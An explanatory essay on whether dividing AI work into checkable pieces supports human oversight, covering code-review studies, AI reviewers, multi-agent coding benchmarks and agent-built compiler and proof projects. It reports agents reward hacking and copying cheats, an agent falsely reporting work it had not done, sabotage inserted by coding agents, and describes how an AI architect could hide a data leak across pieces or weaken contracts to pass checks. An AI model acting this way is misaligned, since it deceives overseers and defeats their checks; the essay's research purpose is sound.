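John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thought that results like Ought's were predictable. In 2022 he argued that people are generally bad at breaking cognitive problems into parts, and that oversight methods that rely on this are therefore hopeless. He presented this as a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions, not his considered view.

His main evidence came from ordinary working life. He argued that most people in large organisations are trying to help, but the organisations still work badly because good coordination and interfaces are scarce. In his example, a business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but one person who knew both would usually write a better contract than the two of them together. Businesses have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries, and there is still no general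 solution.

Wentworth accepted that some work, such as assembly-line production, divides well. But he argued that if people rely on division to make AI safe, a single important subproblem that they can't divide may ruin the result.

He also cited the relay test. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless, and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Ought's account is less negative, and describes one puzzle on which players quickly built on each other's work and reached the right answer.

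Wei Dai, who has also written about AI alignment, replied that evidence from human institutions may not transfer. Economists attribute much of the inefficiency in organisations to people having different interests. For example, employees may exaggerate their contributions. In amplification, copies of one model or person would all want the same thing, and in theory there could be enough of them that the effort spent on coordination hardly mattered. Dai asked why these copies would still have the problems of a human bureaucracy.

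Wentworth answered that coordination is largely a problem of information. He had worked at startups with about 20 people who mostly shared the same goals but still had plenty of coordination problems. Another commenter described a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other completely, but they spent hours every week negotiating which activities were safe enough. They saved most of that effort by putting a price on risk and letting everyone decide for themselves.

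Wentworth also worried that persuasive answers would spread through a tree whether or not they were true. Someone far down might ignore their subquestion and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If that message is convincing enough, people at each level will pass it on. With very many participants, the messages that reach the top could be extremely persuasive, even if everyone means well.

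Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had predicted the relay's difficulties before anyone played it, expecting one of the harder puzzles to take more than 50 times as long as it would take him alone. He was still more optimistic about AI, partly because designers can work out a detailed way of cooperating once and give it to every copy of a model, whereas a human organisation has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted this argument, but thought that if so much depended on it, testing it on people should be a high priority.

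Coding agents provide some evidence on the dispute between Wentworth and Dai, because they can be copies of one model with no careers to protect. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of requests that affect the same code and appear to conflict, although one program can satisfy both. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent that received both requests succeeded in 62% of cases. Two copies that received one request each and worked at the same time, unaware of each other, succeeded in 16%. Letting the agents exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. They usually discussed the right topics, but some read messages too late or agreed on a design and then did not follow it.

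*The Specification Gap* (2026) also found a loss of 25 to 30 percentage points when several agents shared a programming task, even with full specifications. The researchers deliberately gave the agents conflicting habits for storing data, so the loss may be smaller in ordinary use.

These results favour Wentworth's view that coordination is difficult even without rival interests. They are weaker evidence against amplification, in which an expert divides the work, because nobody had that job in Mediratta and colleagues' parallel tests.

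Even with good coordination, some pieces would still be hard to judge by themselves. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI is scheming (secretly pursuing goals of its own). This question is much narrower than whether the AI is safe, but experts may disagree about it too, and a wrong answer could invalidate any safety assessment that relies on the experiment.

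## Are small pieces of AI-written code easier to check?

Reviewers find a larger share of the faults in small code changes than in large ones, but splitting a large change does not necessarily help them find more, because they still have the same amount of code to read. Both results come from experiments on human-written code. Developers who supervise AI agents leave much of the checking to tests and AI reviewers, which can miss the same faults as the AI that wrote the code.

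### Small changes and split changes

In *Working Memory, Code Ordering and Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) had 50 people, mostly professional developers, look for faults in one small change to a text editor and then in two large ones. The researchers had planted most of the faults, so they could count the ones reviewers missed.

| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
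|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Faults in the change | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Average number found | 1.76 | 3.16 | 3.5 |
| Detection rate | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Faults found per 1,000 lines | 57 | 6.4 | 15 |
| Average review time | 8.5 minutes | 23.9 minutes | 26.9 minutes |

Reviewers found the same share of the faults in both changes, but they found more than twice as many per line in change B because it had more than twice as many per line. Most teams don't know how many faults their reviewers missed, so they can calculate only the number found per line. A high number may mean that the reviewers were careful or that the code was bad.

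The faults in the large changes may have been harder to spot, so Baum and colleagues also compared faults of a single kind, in which a function receives two values in the wrong order. Reviewers caught such a fault 76% of the time in the small change. When change A was the first large change they read, they caught a similar fault in it only 36% of the time. Tiredness probably does not explain the difference, since people who read A last did about as well on this kind of fault. Haste might explain it, because reviewers spent about 16 seconds per line on the small change and three seconds per line on A. Baum and colleagues could not tell whether the large changes overloaded people or made them try less hard.

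Even the 59% for the small change is far below the 90% detection rate assumed in the earlier calculation with sixteen pieces.

When an architect divides a task, the reviewer gets the same code in smaller portions. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) tested this, which Baum and colleagues did not. In the study, 28 developers and students reviewed about 100 lines of changes to a small arcade game. The changes contained three planted faults. Half of the reviewers received the changes as a single pull request (a proposed change that others review before it joins the project). The other half received them as two pull requests, one adding a feature and one reorganising existing code.

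The group with the single request found 20 of 42 possible faults (48%), and the group with two requests found 17 (40%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Splitting did reduce false alarms from six to one, which matters because reviewers also need to recognise good code. But 100 lines is already a small change, and with 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. In an earlier user study that di Biase and colleagues describe, students did better on review tasks when the changes were split.

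### Changes written by AI

Research on AI-written changes has mostly looked at whether projects accept them. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises studies showing that projects merge larger agent-written changes less often, and one analysis found this for every agent it covered. A large change may go unmerged because a reviewer found a fault in it, or because nobody wanted to read it. In one of the studies, one of the most common reasons for rejection was that reviewers abandoned the request.

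None of these studies measured what share of the faults reviewers caught. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that existing research shows little about how individual reviewers assess AI-written changes. Nobody seems to have run an experiment like Baum and colleagues' with AI-written code. The results could differ from theirs, because AI may make different kinds of mistakes than people do, and reviewers may be more or less suspicious of AI-written code.

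Often no person reviews AI-written code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 9,616 agent-written pull requests and found that 69.9% had either no recorded review or reviews only by other agents. Human review, when it happens, may also take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code.

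### What developers inspect and what they skip

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve of them worked for the same large technology company as the researchers. The developers divided tasks into chunks that affected few files and that they could test separately, partly to make review easier. Amasanti and Jahić's questionnaire did not ask about this motive.

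The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, perhaps because small tasks finish quickly. They did most of their checking afterwards, by comparing the old and new versions of each file and running tests. One developer read every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. After each correction there was more to read, because the agent might also have changed something else.

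To save time, the developers used four shortcuts:

- They read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, function names and lists of changed files.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know.

The last shortcut is the most worrying for scalable oversight, which is meant for people who lack the AI's knowledge. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". Smaller pieces would not have helped much, because the reviewer lacked knowledge of the language.

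In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work on their own projects and analysed 102 Reddit discussions from May to August 2026. They divide supervision into seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, correcting the agent, fixing code by hand, and updating the instructions that agents reuse. Developers had moved much of their effort into planning. Before an agent started, they wrote down which files it could change and what would count as finished. One developer broke features into smaller parts than when writing code by hand, and reported better results.

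Many did something else while the agent worked, such as planning another task or watching YouTube. They also had other agents do much of the reviewing, and looked at the code only after several rounds of automatic review. Some chose reviewing agents from a different company than the coding agent's, expecting them to miss different faults. Neither study measured how many faults these habits catch.

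### More pieces than people can read

Dividing the code into small pieces leaves the same amount to review. If an agent writes 10,000 lines in a day and a reviewer checks them in 31-line pieces at the pace of Baum and colleagues' small change, the review would take about 46 hours. In eight hours the reviewer would get through about 17% of the pieces and catch 59% of the faults in them, or roughly 10% of all the faults. At the faster pace of change A, the reviewer could read all 10,000 lines in about eight hours and catch about 35% of the faults.

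These figures are rough. The small change was also a warm-up, so people were still getting used to the task, and nobody reviews code well for eight hours straight. But the figures show that when time is too short, reading small pieces carefully can catch fewer faults than reading everything quickly. Small pieces help most when the reviewer can read all of them or knows which ones are risky.

In practice, changes are becoming larger and more numerous. In the LeadDev survey that Kerner reports on, half of respondents said that developers were opening at least 25% more pull requests than before they adopted AI tools, 67% said that pull requests had grown larger, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck. Although 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-written code, these reviews vary in depth. Fifty-eight percent said they understood the intent but not every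 detail, and 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Only 18% said that reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of the system.

Other data suggests the same, though some of it comes from vendors, and a vendor also sponsored the survey. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which monitors software teams. As teams used more AI, the number of pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3%.

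Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, compared pull requests from early 2024, before coding agents were common, with those from the second quarter of 2026, using open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. Human reviewers' comments per 1,000 changed lines fell to 36% of the earlier level for pull requests that showed signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. About 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use still received a human review, much as before. The reviewers may be paying less attention to each line, although cleaner code would also attract fewer comments.

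### Testing the people who approve the code

Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" for companies that use AI to do AI research. An independent auditor chooses a finished contribution, studies it, and summons the people responsible at short notice. They have to explain, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes and without AI's help, how the work functions, why they designed it that way and how it fails. At least one person must understand each important aspect. If the team fails, the company cannot release anything that depends on the work until somebody understands it.

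Auditors need to examine only a sample. If nobody properly understands a share *q* of a company's contributions, the chance that *n* random audits include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If *q* is 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding one. If *q* is 5%, the same certainty takes 90 audits.

The LeadDev survey measured only how confident people were that they understood the code, whereas an audit would test whether they did. An audit would not find the faults, however, because a team can understand its code well and still miss a bug, and a failed audit does not identify which other contributions nobody understands.

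The audits also set a different standard from the one in factored cognition. A contribution may consist of hundreds of separate changes, and the team has to explain how they work together. People who had each approved one small piece without seeing the rest would probably fail the audit.

No company has tried comprehension audits yet. Staff might cram before the meeting, and auditors who depend on the company for money or access might be lenient. Bodkin and colleagues hope to limit cramming by giving short notice, and leniency by having an outside body oversee the auditors.

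### When the AI also writes the tests

Automatic tests can check far more code than people can read, but they are most useful when whoever wrote them did not make the same mistakes as the author of the code. Suppose an online shop should subtract a fixed €2 discount before adding sales tax, but an AI writes code that subtracts it afterwards. The code then charges the customer too much. If the AI makes the same mistake when it writes the test, the test checks for that wrong amount and passes.

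If 20% of pieces are faulty and independent tests catch 90% of those, only 2.4% of the pieces that pass are faulty. But if half of the faults come from misunderstandings also built into the tests, the tests can't catch those faults, and the figure rises to 12%, although the test report looks just as good. Some of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees recognised this problem. One was willing to leave AI-written code unread, but only if people took full responsibility for the tests.

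Tests also lose some of their value when an agent can run them and revise its code until they pass. The code may then satisfy the tests without doing the job, even if the agent had no intention to cheat. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which agents fix real software problems, and people have screened its tests for fairness. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), a stricter set of tests rejected 18.6% of 14,446 solutions that had passed the benchmark's tests. Some of the rejected solutions may have been acceptable, because the stricter tests sometimes require details that the original problem description did not mention.

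### How much do AI reviewers catch?

In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out mistakes in ChatGPT's code to the people rating it. Many teams now let AI reviewers accept or reject code on their own.

Shen and colleagues tested three of Anthropic's models as reviewers on 90 agent-written patches (small code changes that fix a problem) for Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 came from problems with strengthened tests and had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong. The reviewers could read the project's code and run their own tests. The table shows the share of wrong patches they accepted at each effort setting.

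| Reviewer | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

The best detection rate was therefore 55%. Opus rejected only two of the 35 correct patches at each setting, so its reviews were still useful. If one in six patches is wrong, accepting only those that Opus approves at high effort raises the share of correct patches from 83% to 91%.

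These were hard cases because ordinary tests had already missed the faults. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stricter test may check for something the problem description doesn't require, so the true detection rate may also be higher. The study did not compare patches of different sizes, so it does not show whether AI reviewers do better on small ones.

A second review may add very little. Two independent reviewers who each catch 55% of wrong patches would together catch about 80%. But when Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 patches again, it gave the same verdict every time. They also tested two wrong patches from outside the main sample, and all three models accepted both at every effort level, which made nine reviews per patch. If those reviews had been independent, a wrong patch would have passed all nine less than 1% of the time. The three models come from the same company, so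 a reviewer from another company might have caught the faults.

In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents had written, and 74% said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This check removes false alarms but does not catch faults the tool missed.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

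Pieces can also become faulty together because agents copy each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with six leading AI models and 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the bad test. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the bad test.

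Of the agents working alone, 7% broke this rule. In teams, agents could look at a record of their teammates' work, including whether it had passed the tests. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated, but 94% of the agents who saw a cheat that had passed cheated too. In networks where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

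A reviewer that catches cheats does not fully stop agents from cheating. Vaid added an AI reviewer that approved only one of 172 cheats. But 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves, even though the cheat was nearly always marked as rejected.

This breaks the assumption, used in the earlier calculations, that pieces fail independently. Suppose 100 agents each complete one piece, 7% of them cheat, and a check catches 95% of the cheats. The chance that at least one cheat gets through is 30%, compared with about 3% with ten agents. If all 100 agents then see the accepted cheat and 94% of them copy it, the next round will contain 94 cheats instead of seven. About five of them will pass the same check, and a reviewer who estimated the fault rate from the first round will greatly underestimate the rate in the second.

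Dividing a task among more agents therefore creates more opportunities for a first cheat to go undetected and spread. The real risk should be lower than in this example, because every agent in Vaid's experiments faced a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

The models also differed greatly. When agents could see one accepted cheat, 96% of those using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated, as did 58% of those using GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may not be true of Anthropic's models in general, since another study that Vaid cites found that an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models did.

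Honest agents could slow the spread by posting warnings. After one agent cheated, 61 of 80 teammates did the same if nobody objected, compared with 12 after one warning and two after a second. Bringing in a new agent also helped. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first one's written notes, 39% cheated.

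The surest protection would be to stop agents from seeing each other's work, as strict factored cognition requires. Agents that were copies of one model could still make the same mistakes, but mistakes could not spread from one agent to another. In programming, however, agents that cannot see each other's work often produce pieces that do not fit together.

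## Can correct pieces still make a faulty system, and who should divide the work?

Correct pieces can still make a faulty system when one piece relies on something another does not provide, or when the fault lies in the system as a whole rather than in any single piece. Preventing such faults is largely the architect's job, which Amasanti and Jahić assign to people. AI agents now do part of that job, but in the large projects Anthropic has described, people still set the goal, arranged the checks and often helped divide the work.

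### What an architect decides

Parnas (1972) argued in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* that the benefits of modules depend on how the architect chooses them. After comparing a conventional division of a system with an unconventional one, Parnas concluded that starting from a flowchart is "almost always incorrect". In an online shop, starting from a flowchart would mean making a module for each step of an order, such as adding up the basket, charging the customer, updating the stock and emailing a receipt. Parnas recommended that architects instead list the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and give each one a module that hides it from the other modules.

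How the shop stores money is such a decision. If all four steps handle amounts directly, each contains an assumption about whether 1200 means €1,200 or €12.00. A programmer who later adds Japanese yen, which have no cents, has to find and change every such assumption. If the other modules instead call a single money module to add, compare or print amounts, the programmer changes only that module. Somebody reviewing the receipt code also doesn't need to know how the shop stores money.

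An architect also keeps the design consistent. If four programmers each decide how to report a failed payment, the shop may end up with four kinds of error message, and other code has to handle them all. AI agents tend to cause a similar problem by writing code that already exists elsewhere in the project. Carlini saw this often enough that he assigned one of the agents building the C compiler to merge duplicates. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to a model from November 2026, still lists duplicated code among the problems users may notice.

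The division also determines how much the workers have to communicate. A team of *n* workers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four workers, 120 for 16 and 499,500 for 1,000. No team can keep half a million pairs in agreement, so a large team needs a division that lets most workers ignore most of the others.

### A customer pays 100 times too much

Suppose two agents write the shop's pricing and payment modules. The pricing module returns the total in cents, but the payment module takes an amount in euros. For a basket that costs €12.00, the pricing module returns 1200, and its test passes because 1200 is the right number of cents. The payment module's test calls it with 12 and passes because the bank receives a request for €12.00. When the modules run together, the customer pays €1,200.

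A contract is an explicit statement of what a piece requires and what it then guarantees. Computer scientists have a simple rule for when two contracts fit together. Piece *A* followed by piece *B* turns *P* into *R* if

1. *A* turns *P* into *Q*, meaning that if *P* is true before *A* runs, *Q* is true afterwards;
2. *B* turns *Q′* into *R*; and
3. *Q* implies *Q′*.

In the shop, the letters stand for these statements:

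| | Statement |
|---|---|
| *P* | The basket contains valid items |
| *Q* | The number is the order's total in cents |
| *Q′* | The number is the order's total in euros |
| *R* | The bank charges the customer the order's total |

Both modules meet their contracts, so conditions 1 and 2 hold. Condition 3 fails because one module supplies the total in cents and the other expects it in euros. Condition 3 also fails in the earlier payment example, where the bank relies on the order number staying the same, but it changes and causes a double charge.

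*Q* may guarantee more than *Q′* requires. If the pricing module guarantees a total between 1 and 1,000,000 cents and the payment module requires any positive number of cents, the two modules fit together. If the conditions were swapped, the pricing module could produce totals that the payment module cannot handle.

The rule is encouraging for task decomposition because checking condition 3 is the kind of self-contained task that factored cognition needs. At each junction between two pieces, a reviewer compares two short statements and doesn't have to read any code. A chain of 16 pieces has 15 junctions, and if every piece and every junction is sound, so is the whole chain.

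However, somebody has to write the contracts in enough detail. If both contracts mention only "the order's total, as a number", the junction looks sound and the customer still pays €1,200. People leave out units because they seem obvious, and a reviewer who sees only the two contracts cannot tell that their writers had different units in mind.

Some programming languages, such as Dafny, check contracts automatically. Programmers write contracts next to the code, and a verifier tries to prove that the code meets them for every possible input. *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023) explains that when one piece of code uses another, the verifier relies only on the second piece's contract, not its code. A programmer can therefore rewrite one piece without rechecking the rest, as long as the piece's contract stays the same. Testing is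 still useful in Dafny, mainly for finding mistakes in the contracts.

### What the rule leaves open

Some properties belong to the whole system. If an order passes through 20 pieces and each finishes within its limit of 0.3 seconds, the customer may still wait six seconds. An architect can prevent this by setting a limit for the whole order and dividing it among the pieces, because the times add up.

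Security is harder to divide. Suppose one module logs every payment request so that engineers can investigate failures, and another sends the logs to an outside support company each night. Both modules do what their contracts require, but together they give the company customers' card numbers. The architect could forbid card numbers in the logs, but would first have to think of this combination.

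The rule also assumes that nothing else changes between *A* and *B*. If two customers order the last pair of shoes at the same moment, the shop may check the stock for both before it records either sale, and so sell the same pair twice. Each order would have gone through correctly on its own.

Finally, *R* may not be what anyone wanted. The shop might correctly charge the order's total to a customer who expected to pay with a gift card. No check on pieces or junctions can find this fault, because every piece serves the wrong goal. The contracts must be exhaustive for the same reason that a divided evaluation must be in recursive reward modeling.

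### Can AI models write contracts that fit together?

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, tested AI models on 400 Dafny programs, each made of two to five functions that use one another's results. In 300 of the programs, the functions form a simple chain. The researchers removed the functions' contracts and asked the models to write new ones that would let the verifier prove the whole program correct.

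Even with eight attempts per program, the strongest model succeeded on 2% of the chains, and most models succeeded on less than 1%. Models had succeeded more than 58% of the time on earlier benchmarks with single functions. A model with an independent 58% chance on each function would get three functions right about 20% of the time. But the earlier benchmarks used other functions and asked for different annotations, so some of the gap may come from harder tasks.

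In one example from Xu and colleagues' 2025 version of the paper, a function adds up the digits of a number, and the next function requires an input that isn't negative. A sum of digits is never negative, so the program works. But the model left this guarantee out of the first function's contract, and the verifier rejected the program because it could check only the contract, not the code inside the function. Condition 3 fails on paper both here and in the shop example, but this failure is milder because the program still runs correctly. Contracts that were too weak, too strong or incomplete accounted for 39.2% of the 900 failures that the researchers analysed.

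How the researchers made the programs suggests that feedback is very important. Claude Sonnet 4 translated 1,200 Python programs into Dafny one fragment at a time, with the verifier checking each fragment and up to ten rounds of corrections. This produced 564 verified programs (47%). The researchers used 300 of them for the 2025 test, in which the same model had to restore the contracts without feedback. It succeeded on about 3% of them in eight attempts. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because during the translation the model could also change the code to suit the contracts.

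Current models would probably do better. The 2026 thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* reports that the best score on DafnyBench, one of the earlier benchmarks, rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% with newer models. DafnyBench mostly tests local repairs, though, so the improvement may not extend fully to contracts between functions.

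Similar gaps appear without formal contracts. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) examines 2,598 AI-written answers to questions that take several steps of reasoning. Annotators judged whether each step was sound, whether the reasoning addressed the question, and whether the final answer followed from the reasoning. In 313 answers, the reasoning missed the question or didn't support the final answer. Every step was sound in 145 of those, so a reviewer who checked only the steps would have approved nearly half of the 313.

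Larger jobs may make such mismatches more common. *SkillHorizon* (2026) tests five models on long tasks composed of smaller skills. In one of its seven environments, agents sometimes ran a script successfully and passed on its exact output, but the next stage rejected it. The rejection rate rose from 3.4% for the smallest workloads to 16.5% for the largest. Most of the rejected results failed requirements on historical sources or current audience loads.

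### When two agents share a coding job

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. Each agent had to add one feature and could not see the other's instructions or code, but the two could exchange messages at any time. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. They had already written code that passed both sets of tests, so they knew each task was possible.

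Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks. A single agent that had to add both features succeeded about twice as often. In a smaller trial with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each agent had the same independent chance of doing its part correctly, success would have fallen only to about 57% with three agents and 47% with four. One would expect the faster decline if the agents' parts also had to fit together in pairs, since two agents form one pair and four form six.

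Messages helped agents avoid editing the same lines, but did not significantly raise the success rate. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of runs ended in a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. In one failed run, the agents carefully agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use. As with the pricing and payment modules, they had settled where the pieces met but not what would pass between them, so their changes merged without a conflict but didn't work together.

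The researchers also read 50 failed runs to find out why coordination broke down. The most common cause, in 42%, was that an agent ignored what its partner had clearly told it. In another 32%, an agent broke a promise. One promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported doing so, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner had relied on the promise and could not see the code. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents should exchange information a partner can check, such as the exact first line of a new function, which shows what inputs it takes.

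These results partly reflect bad division. The researchers deliberately chose features that affect the same code, and in 77.3% of tasks even their own separate solutions conflicted. A good architect would give both features to one agent, have the agents work one after the other, or first agree on an interface. CooperBench therefore shows the harm in dividing a job where its parts are tightly coupled, and is weaker evidence about jobs that an architect has divided well.

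The models are also from 2025, although Mediratta and colleagues later found a large loss with Claude Opus 4.8 too. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares several generations of models on a more open-ended task. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 teams opened 876 and 980 pull requests, but most of their work was never merged into the project. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview teams merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both worked on the same files and merged most of their changes.

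The newer models had learned to avoid conflicts between pieces, but no team produced a game that somebody would want to play, whichever model it used. The games didn't run at a playable speed, and their interfaces were incomprehensible. Putting one agent in charge as "CEO" made little difference. A person could find these problems by playing for a few minutes, but not by checking merge rates.

### What people did when agent teams built large systems

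The 16 agents that wrote Carlini's C compiler had no architect in the usual sense, and none of them coordinated the rest. Carlini specified that the compiler should need no outside software, behave like the established compiler GCC, compile Linux and support several types of processor, and he chose some of the internal design. Within these limits, each agent picked whatever seemed the most obvious next problem and created a small file to tell the others it had taken that task.

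Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback. When new features started breaking old ones, he added automatic checks that kept faulty changes out. The project took two weeks and nearly $20,000 in computing costs.

The agents' way of dividing the work failed when they reached Linux. Earlier, each agent could work on a different failing test, but compiling Linux was one large task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini had to find a new way to divide the work, so he used GCC to compile most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler for the rest. If Linux then ran, the files compiled by the agents' compiler were fine. If it didn't, an agent could switch more files back to GCC until it found the cause. This let different agents look for different bugs.

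Even this did not find every fault. Some pairs of files worked when the new compiler handled either one, but failed when it handled both. Checking each file separately would have missed these faults. With 1,000 files there are 499,500 pairs, so Carlini narrowed down large groups of files instead of trying every pair. The approach also relied on a trusted compiler that could replace the new one for any file. Someone supervising an AI that does something new will rarely have a trusted substitute for every piece.

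Chris Lattner, who created the programming language Swift, later reviewed the compiler's code. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Lattner was generally impressed and concluded that design and stewardship become more important as AI automates coding.

AI agents took over more of the architect's work in an Anthropic project to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check. In September 2026, dozens of agents completed the proof in 11 days under a researcher's direction. Early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded with a platform that recorded how each statement depended on smaller ones. Any agent could split a statement into parts, and the others could see which parts were ready to work on.

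*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeat with 1,000 agents, without that platform or a researcher to direct the work. One lead agent divided the work among the other 999. They finished in 28.7 hours, and their proof was one-seventh as long as the earlier one.

People still did much of the dividing. They gave the agents 60 statements to prove, of which 59 were milestones on the way to the theorem, along with 47 smaller results from the September proof. The lead agent had to divide the work between these milestones but did not have to find them. This head start probably explains part of the improvement in speed and length.

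| Project | What people specified | Who divided the work | How people or programs checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | The goal, some of the design and a few special roles | The agents, until Carlini found a way to divide the work on Linux | Test suites and comparison with GCC |
| Proof, September | The theorem, with direction during the work | The agents, on a platform that tracked dependencies | A proof checker |
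| Proof, November | 60 statements, 47 earlier results and the hierarchy | The lead agent, between the milestones | A proof checker and an automatic grader |
| Fantasy game | The type of game and, in some runs, team roles | The agents | Researchers judged the finished games |

The proof succeeded and the games failed partly because the proof's junctions could be checked more thoroughly. A proof checker rejects any step that does not follow from earlier ones, so it enforces condition 3 everywhere. It doesn't establish that the final statement is the one people had in mind, so Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the theorem proved by the agents in September matched the one in an established mathematics library. No such comparison was possible for the games, because there was no exact statement of what makes a game fun.

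### Should an AI divide the work?

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents at once. Most put considerable effort into deciding how to split the work and keep the agents from interfering with one another. The researchers then built a tool that helps developers plan around dependencies and shows which agents need attention. With it, 16 developers completed short coding tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at their busiest.

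An AI architect could remove more of this bottleneck. No person could give detailed instructions to 999 helpers and answer their questions within 29 hours. Long and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which better tools for finding dependencies and coordinating agents raised the pass rate by 14% and more than doubled the speed. This suggests that dividing work well improves the work as well as saving people time.

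People can also divide a job badly. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents looked for security holes in 15 open-source projects. When the researchers told each agent which part of the code to search, the agents found 21 holes. When 45 agents chose for themselves where to look and shared what they learned, they found 266, although they used about four times as much computation. Roughly half of the 266 were outside the core code that the researchers had assigned in the first trial. Within the core code, the two methods did about equally well per unit of computation, so the agents' main advantage was that they also searched places the researchers had left out.

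The case against an AI architect is that whoever divides the work also decides what the reviewers see. An AI that wanted to leak card numbers could ask one agent for detailed logs and another for nightly uploads, and neither agent would need to know why. Reviewers who each check one module would see nothing to object to. An honest architect could create the same fault by accident. If it misunderstands the goal, the misunderstanding goes into every contract, and checking the pieces against those contracts won't reveal it.

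People may not be good at noticing such plans. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitoring system warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code. As far as Long and colleagues describe it, the study did not spread the sabotage over several pieces, which would probably make it even harder to spot. Their own tool did not help with this problem either. Developers who used it didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents.

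An overseer can check a division without reading all the code, by checking at each split whether the pieces' contracts fit together and add up to the contract of the whole. Suppose an AI divides a program into ten parts, each of those into ten more, and so on until there are 10,000 functions. It makes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 splits. At 15 minutes each, a person would need about 278 hours to review them all, but less than three hours for the 11 splits at the top two levels. A mistake in one of those 11 can affect a tenth of the program or more, so a person's time is best spent on them.

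Reviewing only the top levels leaves 1,100 splits to automatic checks or other AI reviewers. Even if each split independently has a 99.9% chance of being sound, the chance that all 1,111 are sound is only about 33%. Programs such as Dafny's verifier could check many of the lower splits, but only against the contracts they receive. An AI that writes both the code and the contracts can make the check easier to pass by writing weaker contracts. For example, a payment module could meet the contract "returns a payment status" without charging anyone.

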